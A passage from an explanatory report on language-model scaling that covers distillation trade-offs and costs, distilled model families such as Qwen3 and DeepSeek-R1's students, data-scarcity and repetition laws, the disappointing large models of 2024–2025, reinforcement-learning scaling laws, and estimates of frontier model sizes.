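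The researchers saw the same effect in small networks solving an artificial puzzle. A student learned best from a teacher of intermediate size, and training a large teacher further could also make the student worse. The gap therefore depends on how much the teacher has learned as well as on its size.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, looked for the gap in other measures of quality. They trained 24 teachers of four sizes, each on between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens. Every teacher then taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters over 50 billion tokens. The table shows how much the student's average accuracy on 15 tests improved over ordinary training, in percent of the original score:

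| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| 30 billion | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 300 billion | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Among the teachers with the most training, the one the same size as the student worked best and the largest worked worst. The largest teacher was most helpful when it had been trained on only 30 billion tokens. Even a teacher smaller than the student could help if the researchers gave its predictions a low weight in the loss.

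These differences are small. The student's average score was about 40 percent, so improvements of 4.3 and 2.8 percent are less than a percentage point apart, and Lu and Liu describe the test results as noisy. But they found a similar order when they measured how well the student predicted other kinds of text. On text like the training data, their results agree with Apple's law, and the teacher's loss largely determines the benefit. On other text and on tests, two teachers with the same loss can differ in value, so a laboratory that chooses a teacher by its loss may pick the wrong one.

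### Charging for the teacher

Whether distillation saves money depends on which costs a laboratory counts. By the usual rules for training and forward passes, the full bill is

total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

for a teacher with N_T parameters trained on D_T tokens. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's predictions and the teacher's training. (The Apple group used a more exact count that includes attention.)

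Take a teacher with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and a student with 40 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion. Training the teacher takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its predictions take 8 × 10²⁴, and training the student takes 2.4 × 10²⁴. Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four ways of charging these costs to the student:

| Costs charged to the student | When this makes sense | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
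|---|---|---|
| Its own training | The teacher and its stored predictions already exist | 2.4 |
| Its own training and the predictions | The teacher already exists | 10.4 |
| Its own training and the teacher's training | Many students share stored predictions, but the teacher is new | 38.4 |
| All three | The laboratory trains a teacher for this student alone | 46.4 |

The paper's main finding is that training a teacher for only one student gives no advantage. When the compute budget included the teacher's training, the student was worse than a model of the same size that used the whole budget for ordinary training, except at very large budgets, where the two were equal. In the example, 46.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train the 40-billion-parameter model directly on 193 trillion tokens, if that much text were available.

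Distillation can be worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as answering customers' questions. The teacher helps the student reach a given loss sooner, but it does not lower the best loss that a model of that size can reach. With enough text and compute, ordinary training matches distillation, and it does better unless the teacher is exactly right for the student. For larger students, distillation keeps its advantage up to larger budgets of text and compute.

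The 40-billion-parameter student may already be close to this limit. The corrected Chinchilla constants give it a loss of 1.95 after ordinary training on 10 trillion tokens and 1.92 with unlimited text, so a perfect teacher could lower its loss by less than 0.04. Training with the teacher's predictions would use as much compute as training directly on 43 trillion tokens, which by the same formula would achieve about two fifths of that reduction. If text is plentiful, the lab might do nearly as well without a teacher. But loss is an incomplete measure here too, since Lu and Liu saw larger gains on unfamiliar text than on text like the training data.

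### Sharing the teacher and storing its predictions

A laboratory that wants several small models can divide the teacher's cost among them. It can also compute the teacher's predictions once, store them and use the same text for every student. For students like the one in the example, the cost of each, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, is:

| Number of students | Predictions computed for each student | Predictions computed once and stored |
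|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 4.6 |

Storing the teacher's outputs lets the compute per student approach 2.4, the amount used in ordinary training, as more students share the teacher. Without storage, it cannot fall below 10.4.

The difficulty is the size of the files. With the vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens in the Apple experiments, one set of probabilities takes up 129 kilobytes. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that storing the probabilities for their text collection would take 260 petabytes, roughly as much data as the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator recorded in its first ten years. The 10 trillion tokens in the example would need five times as much.

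A laboratory can store only the 128 largest probabilities for each token, which would reduce the storage needed to about 10 petabytes. In Apple's experiments, this raised the student's loss by 0.11, but the increase almost disappeared when the researchers gave ordinary training a 30 percent weight in the loss.

The best teacher also depends on how its compute is counted. If its predictions are stored and reused, a compute-optimal teacher takes the least compute. If the teacher has to run again for every student, the laboratory should overtrain a smaller one, as it would a model with many users, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. If all the teacher's compute is counted toward a single student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. A laboratory would not build a 400-billion-parameter teacher just to train one 40-billion-parameter model, but it might well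 use one that it had built for other reasons.

Such a laboratory also saves compute on serving, because each token takes 80 billion FLOP from the student instead of 800 billion from the teacher. If the student replaces the teacher for some customers, they get a weaker model, but the savings equal the 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP spent on distillation after about 14 trillion tokens.

Apple's study, by Busbridge and colleagues, is the most thorough account of these trade-offs, but it used one collection of English web text and models much smaller than the leading ones. It also tested only pretraining in which the smaller model learns to match the teacher's probabilities. According to Lu and Liu, recent commercial models learn mainly from text written by a teacher model, and Busbridge and colleagues say they can't be sure their results apply to this method.

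### Families that laboratories have documented

Busbridge and colleagues list Gemma, Google's open family, and Gemini, its commercial one, among those in which distillation during pretraining produced better models than ordinary training. Google reported in 2024 that it had distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and customers could use both. According to Hugging Face, Google also used an improved form of distillation in Gemma 3's post-training, where the teacher was a large model already trained to follow instructions. Nvidia made its Minitron models by combining distillation with cutting parts out of a larger model. Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models.

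The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes six models that learned from two larger ones. Five of the students are dense, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the sixth is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One teacher has 32 billion parameters, and the other has 235 billion, 22 billion of them active. The students first trained on answers that the teachers had written, some with long reasoning and some without. Then they wrote their own answers in both styles and learned to match a teacher's probabilities for them. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba said this took about a tenth of the chip time that reinforcement learning would have taken and gave better results.

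This distillation happened in post-training, after the small Qwen3 models had learned from ordinary text. The small models got their reasoning and style of answer from the large ones, but not their basic knowledge of language. Alibaba also published both teacher models, so in this case distillation did not involve withholding the largest model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known students of a reasoning model, meaning smaller models trained on its output, come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions to problems and fine-tuned existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on these solutions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores, in percent, for R1 and the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science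 questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH, but it lost much more on AIME and GPQA. Its 33.8 percent on GPQA is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. How far a developer can shrink a model by distillation depends heavily on the task.

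The 32-billion-parameter student mainly saves memory compared with R1. It uses nearly as much arithmetic per token, because R1 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. At two bytes per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters take up 1.3 terabytes, while the student's take up 64 gigabytes.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the students did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter student based on Meta's Llama also beat OpenAI's o1-mini at programming and mathematics.

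This kind of distillation takes very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough. Generating them takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total is about 1/4,000 of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. This total excludes the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done.

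Outsiders have to infer how OpenAI makes its "mini" models and how large they are. Epoch AI treats them as distilled and, judging by their speed, thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the full models. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be better suited to particular tests than to general use. It doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher would keep the same range of abilities.

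### Small teachers and large students

On-policy distillation also works from small models to large ones. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all 25 teacher-student pairings of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each teacher on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, while the students had learned only to follow instructions. Each student wrote solutions to the same problems, and its teacher graded the tokens.

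The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7 percent on new problems with the smallest teacher, which could solve only 39.8 percent itself, and 87.3 percent with a teacher of its own size. The student outperformed the smallest teacher largely because it already solved roughly 70 percent before this training. It seems to have learned useful habits from the teacher's grading and combined them with knowledge that the teacher lacked.

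For the smallest student, the capacity gap appeared again. It reached 40.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0 with 7 billion and 37.7 with 14 billion. Across all the pairs, a larger teacher helped only until it was about as large as the student. Bao and colleagues fitted the share of problems that the student still got wrong at its best:

student's error = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (teacher's error)^0.95

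N_S and N_T are in billions of parameters, and a teacher larger than the student counts as having the student's size. The positive exponent on N_T means that of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one is better. To test this, the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter student a 3-billion-parameter teacher that had done only a tenth of its reinforcement learning and scored 66.0 percent. The formula predicted a score of 74.1 percent for the student, which reached 73.8. A fully trained teacher half the size of the first scored lower, at 63.6 percent, but brought the student to 77.5.

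The prediction was impressive, but the teacher's size may not explain the result. The larger teacher had barely begun its specialized training, so it may have had less new to teach. The experiments also cover only one model family and one subject, with a single run for each pair.

The choice of method mattered most when the teacher was weak. Training the 14-billion-parameter student first on text written by the smallest teacher lowered its performance almost to the teacher's level, and later on-policy training didn't restore it. The student's best score was 19.4 points lower than with on-policy training alone. When the teacher and student were the same size, learning from the teacher's text was less than a point worse.

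Training the large student directly with reinforcement learning still gave better results than training it with any weak teacher. A small teacher is attractive mainly because a lab can train it once with little compute and reuse it for a whole family of models.

### Merging specialists of equal size

In 2026, several laboratories used distillation to combine models instead of shrinking them. A model that goes through reinforcement learning in mathematics, then programming, then tool use tends to lose some of each skill while learning the next. Hugging Face describes a common solution, in which the developer trains several copies of one model, each in a different field, and then uses them all as teachers for a single student. The student generates answers in every field, and the teachers score its tokens.

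DeepSeek and Xiaomi used this method for DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash, and Nvidia used it with more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 instead learned from earlier versions of itself, to recover abilities it had lost in later training. For its programming model Composer 2.5, the software company Cursor used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher was given a hint about how to behave, and the student learned to behave that way without it.

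The specialists are usually the same size as the student. They are useful as teachers because each has had extra training in one field, and the student can end up with a broader range of skills than any of them. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from a report of distillation that the developer has a larger unreleased model.

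## Scarce data, disappointing giants and the turn to reasoning (2024–2026)

A lab that follows the Chinchilla rule needs ten times as much text when its training compute grows a hundredfold, and an overtrained small model needs even more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. At that rate, compute grows about a thousandfold in five years, and a lab following the rule would need about 32 times as much text.

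### Training on the same text more than once

A developer who runs short of text can train on it again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with almost 9 billion parameters, to find out what a repeated token is worth. If a collection has U different tokens and the model goes through it R more times after the first pass, their formula for the equivalent amount of new text is

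effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))]

R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 × U |
| 4 | 3.72 × U |
| 8 | 6.6 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Up to about four passes, repeated text is almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so four passes let a laboratory follow the rule up to about 16 times the compute that a single pass would allow. The gains become small after about 16 passes. Some models trained for 44 passes got worse during training, which the formula cannot describe.

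A shortage of text especially limits overtraining. In the earlier worked example, matching a model with 70 billion parameters took 3.6 trillion tokens for a model half its size and 29.4 trillion for one a quarter of its size. If only 1.4 trillion different tokens exist, the half-size model can match it in fewer than three passes through the data. The quarter-size model can never match it, because repeating those tokens endlessly is worth only as much as 22.4 trillion different ones. The less text a developer has, the larger a model must be to reach a given loss.

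Code can fill part of the gap left by scarce text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with Python code without lowering scores on language tasks. They suggest adding enough code to double the size of a text collection and then training on the combined data four times, which gives eight times as many training tokens as the original text.

### How much text there is

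In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of text from the size of Google's index. They put the index at about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Including text that search engines don't index raises the median to 3,100 trillion.

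Much of this text is too poor in quality to use. The researchers estimated that developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of the web text that remains after removing duplicates, and that training on this usable portion repeatedly has the effect of making it three to five times larger. Epoch AI puts the total at about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

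The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or somewhat earlier if they overtrained heavily. By the 20-to-1 rule, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take nearly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

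Public text as a whole therefore probably did not run out in 2024. Good text on particular subjects, such as mathematics, and text in languages with few speakers can run out much sooner.

### Larger models or more passes

When text is scarce, a developer can spend extra compute on more parameters or on more passes over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same kind of discount to parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of text. In their fit, extra parameters lost value faster than extra passes, so they advised training smaller models for longer. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than DeepMind's law recommended reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size.

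Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the opposite advice. They added a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. The simplest version is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

P is a fitted constant. The third term shrinks with every pass, while the last one grows, and it grows faster for large models and small collections. Beyond some budget, further passes do more harm than good, and a larger model is a better use of the compute. To compare the laws, the researchers trained the model that each one recommended for 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

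| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, which treats repeated text as new | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Lovelace and colleagues also found a likely cause of the disagreement. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the basic constants from DeepMind's experiments, which used different software and a different way of splitting text into tokens. When Lovelace's team fitted those constants to the Muennighoff group's own runs, the discount on extra parameters almost vanished, and the two analyses agreed.

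But the new advice depends on the training settings. Developers normally use weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and makes memorising harder. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. With 250 million different tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best plan under normal weight decay was to train a model with 3 billion parameters for two passes over the data. Under strong weight decay, it was to train one with 1 billion parameters for six passes, which reached a clearly lower loss. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises earlier recommendations, including this group's, for keeping such settings fixed as models grow. A laboratory short of text probably does need more parameters than the Chinchilla rule suggests, but nobody has established how many more, and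 Lovelace and colleagues only tested models with up to a few billion.

Kim and colleagues asked how well a laboratory could train a model with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After they tuned the weight decay, to as much as thirty times the usual strength, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions reduced loss further. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

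Running several models for every user would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues distilled eight of them into one model with 300 million parameters, which kept 83 percent of the improvement. A shortage of text therefore gives a laboratory another reason to train something too large to sell and use it to train a smaller model. Stronger weight decay and averaging also reduced the amount of text needed on the larger datasets they tested, but the experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and the researchers had to extrapolate to anything larger.

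### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

Developers often have plenty of general web text and only a little of the kind they want most. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures, such as a small amount of German with unlimited English (*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, 2026). They could repeat the scarce text 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping, because the models were also training on new general text.

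Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss. Filtering the data less strictly also helped. After 30 billion training tokens, a model that repeated only the best 1 percent of a web collection had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for one that used roughly the best 10 percent.

The best number of passes can change sharply with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) used 100 million tokens of specialised text, which made up 80 percent of the training mixture. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 did, with half as much training. A laboratory that copies the best setting from a small model could therefore train a large one for longer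 and make it worse. Wang and Kanamori mention another study in which the best number of passes rose slightly with size, but that study kept tokens per parameter fixed.

Labs can also buy or commission good text, so the shortage is partly a matter of price. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) includes the cost of data in the budget and finds that, as data become more expensive, the best plan uses a smaller dataset and makes more passes over it.

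### Three very large models

While researchers worked out how to get more training out of a limited supply of text, three of the largest models of the period disappointed their developers or customers.

**Claude 3.5 Opus.** In June 2024 Anthropic released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that a small Haiku and a large Opus would follow that year. Haiku came out in October, but Opus never did. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that the company still planned to release it. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024) pointed out that the promise had disappeared from Anthropic's website by December. Anthropic published neither the model's size nor any scores.

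Anonymous sources at Anthropic said that the model hadn't performed as well as it should have, given its size and cost, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of press reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it had performed well, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Lee thought both accounts could be true. Sonnet already beat the older Claude 3 Opus on several tests and cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $75 for the older model. A new Opus that was only somewhat better than Sonnet would have been hard to sell at five times the price.

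OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that OpenAI had used more compute and data than for any of its earlier releases. The company did not disclose the number of parameters. Developers and $200-a-month subscribers got access first. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o.

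GPT-4.5 was much more accurate than its predecessor on short factual questions. It answered 62.5 percent of the SimpleQA test correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. Its advantage in programming was smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real software bugs, GPT-4.5 scored 38 percent and GPT-4o 30.7 percent. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 61 percent, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model*. Its output cost $4.40 per million tokens, about 1/34 of GPT-4.5's price.

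When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it said it might not keep offering such an expensive model to developers. In April it announced that GPT-4.1 was similar or better at many tasks and much cheaper and faster. It removed GPT-4.5 from the developer interface in July, though subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan could still use the model.

**Llama 4 Behemoth.** Meta announced Behemoth on 5 April 2025, when it released the smaller Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. It disclosed that Behemoth had almost 2 trillion total parameters, of which 288 billion were active. Meta also said that the training text for the Llama 4 family contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was trained on that much, its training took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as GPT-3's.

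Meta was already using Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller models while it was still in training. Meta reported that Behemoth scored 73.7 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above GPT-4.5's 71.4. In May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and that some employees doubted whether the gains justified releasing it. Meta never published the model's parameters or a price.

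### Had scaling stopped working?

The press had begun to report a slowdown in November 2024, when GPT-4.5 was known only by its code name, Orion. OpenAI employees said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training but ended up only modestly better, a much smaller gain than GPT-4 had made over GPT-3. Google employees described similar disappointment with the next Gemini. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* concluded that the scaling laws were breaking down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "There is no wall."

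The scaling laws would have predicted a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the predicted loss is 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.90 for a compute-optimal model with GPT-4's compute. Ten times more compute lowers this only to 1.87. The second fall is about a quarter of the first, because compute increased much more between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and GPT-3 had trained on too little text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute GPT-4.5 used, so the factor of ten is only an illustration.

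The data shortage may have reduced the gains as well. OpenAI had trained Orion partly on text written by other models, and employees said this made Orion too similar to those models. The much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than GPT-4.5 in many areas, and The Decoder suggested that one reason was the age of GPT-4.5's training data, which ended in October 2023.

If scaling had stopped working, loss should have stayed above the predicted curve, but none of the three companies published the measurements that would show whether it did. In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called GPT-4.5 evidence that scaling could continue. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the model's large gain on SimpleQA supports him.

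There is better evidence that price was a problem. Lee had argued that a company with a dramatically better model would sell it even at a very high price, so withholding one suggested that the gains were modest. OpenAI then sold GPT-4.5 at fifteen times GPT-4o's output price, and gave cost as a reason for withdrawing it from developers less than five months later. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at $75 per million output tokens, the same price as the old Opus. Buyers would evidently pay for a large model if it did enough that smaller ones couldn't, and labs sold still larger models in 2026.

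The case of Behemoth is less clear. Meta gave its models away, so it had no buyers to lose, and employees' doubts about Behemoth's quality suggest a problem specific to that model. The most likely explanation for the other two is that pretraining still lowered the loss, but each improvement cost more to produce and serve than it was worth to most customers. By then, labs had also found a cheaper way to improve performance in mathematics and programming.

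### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. The score rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning about each question.

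o1 was based on GPT-4o, so OpenAI had achieved this improvement without a larger round of pretraining. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) described a general shift of attention to reasoning as the returns from pretraining diminished. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* presents the two as separate ways to improve a model, both of which the company was still scaling.

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute, so developers could increase it quickly. DeepSeek used about 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3, and that xAI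 made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Reinforcement learning compute can grow this fast only until it takes up a large part of the total budget.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the results of long reinforcement learning runs from their early stages. They measured the share of new mathematics problems that a model solved, which unlike loss cannot rise above 100 percent, and fitted the curve

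R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited training, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to the value for their best method, a model achieves 80 percent of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94 percent at four times C_mid, after which further training adds little.

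The group used more than 400,000 chip-hours on the study. In the longest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, it fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Different training methods had different ceilings, and some that looked better early on ended up worse. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling.

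These forecasts extend over only a factor of two in compute, whereas laboratories have predicted pretraining loss over factors of hundreds or thousands. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In mathematics, both were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable in programming and planning. The study also notes that most runs end long before performance levels off, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate.

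The ceiling depends on the model as well as on the training method. Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters and 109 billion in total. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its estimated ceiling was much higher. Since the two models also differ in design, this comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from size.

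### Why a better base model gains more

Part of the reason is that this kind of training needs some successful attempts to learn from. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the model tried each problem 16 times, and training strengthened the attempts that did better than average. If all 16 failed, there was nothing to strengthen. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it 0.1 percent of the time, the chance is under 2 percent, and nearly all the compute spent on the problem is wasted.

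Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the link between the two stages with chess. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move was right. The researchers combined the results in one law:

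R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is again the compute for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the success rate at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the ranking by loss predicted the ranking by success almost perfectly. Models trained on more tokens also improved faster. At the same number of tokens, larger models improved slightly faster than smaller ones.

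The law can be used to estimate how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. The amount of pretraining text stayed close to the Chinchilla rule.

To see whether the pattern held outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it, trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Again, the versions with more pretraining did better after reinforcement learning and improved faster. This supports the effect of pretraining in language models but doesn't test the effect of size, because all 14 versions had the same number of parameters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) similarly reports that the more problems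 a base model could solve within several attempts, the more it could solve after reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or mainly helps it use its existing ones more reliably. Shen and colleagues found some of both. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong ones. Success on the first attempt rose steadily, while the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts hardly changed in the larger models. More pretraining often raised that chance further than the same amount of reinforcement learning. If these results hold for language models, a lab that wants to solve harder problems cannot rely on reinforcement learning alone.

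### Opposite effects on model size

Long answers make large models expensive to run. At 2N FLOP per token, a model with 40 billion parameters can write 10,000 tokens of reasoning with the same compute that a model with 400 billion needs for 1,000. When answers are ten times longer, a model also serves ten times as many tokens, so the cheapest design becomes smaller and more overtrained.

Reinforcement learning adds to this pressure because the model has to generate the answers it learns from. Generating 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at a single problem and training on them takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters, and ten times as much for one with 80 billion. A laboratory with a fixed budget can therefore train the smaller model on many more problems.

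Stronger base models, however, get better results, which favors larger models. A larger model may need fewer attempts and less training to reach the same score, as Scout did, and may reach scores that the smaller one never will. The better choice of size depends on the task. For routine questions that a small model already answers well, the cost of each extra token matters most. Longer reasoning and more practice help little with problems that the model almost never solves, so a laboratory has to improve the base model first.

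Distillation only partly eases the conflict, because the result still depends on the student model. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, a student with 7 billion parameters scored five points lower than one with 14 billion when both learned from the smallest mathematics teacher. Using a chain of progressively larger teachers, each taught by the one before, gave worse results than learning directly from the smallest.

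## How large the leading models are, and why they grew again (2023–2026)

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders estimate them from price, speed, knowledge and hardware. Two estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of six. The estimates agree more closely that the leading models shrank after GPT-4 and began to grow again in 2025.

### Estimating size from price and speed

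According to press reports, GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion total parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI never confirmed this, though Nvidia used a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T" as an example in a 2024 presentation. Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models had since shrunk, to about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they had kept growing at the rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4, they would have had close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024.

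The method starts from the cost of running the chips. Suppose one Nvidia H200 costs $3 an hour, so an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour. If the server generates 2,000 tokens a second across all users, it generates 7.2 million an hour, at a cost of $3.33 per million. The developer can lower this cost by processing more requests at once, but each user then waits longer for every token. A model of a given size therefore has a minimum cost at each speed, and a larger model costs more at every speed because the chips must fetch and multiply more parameters.

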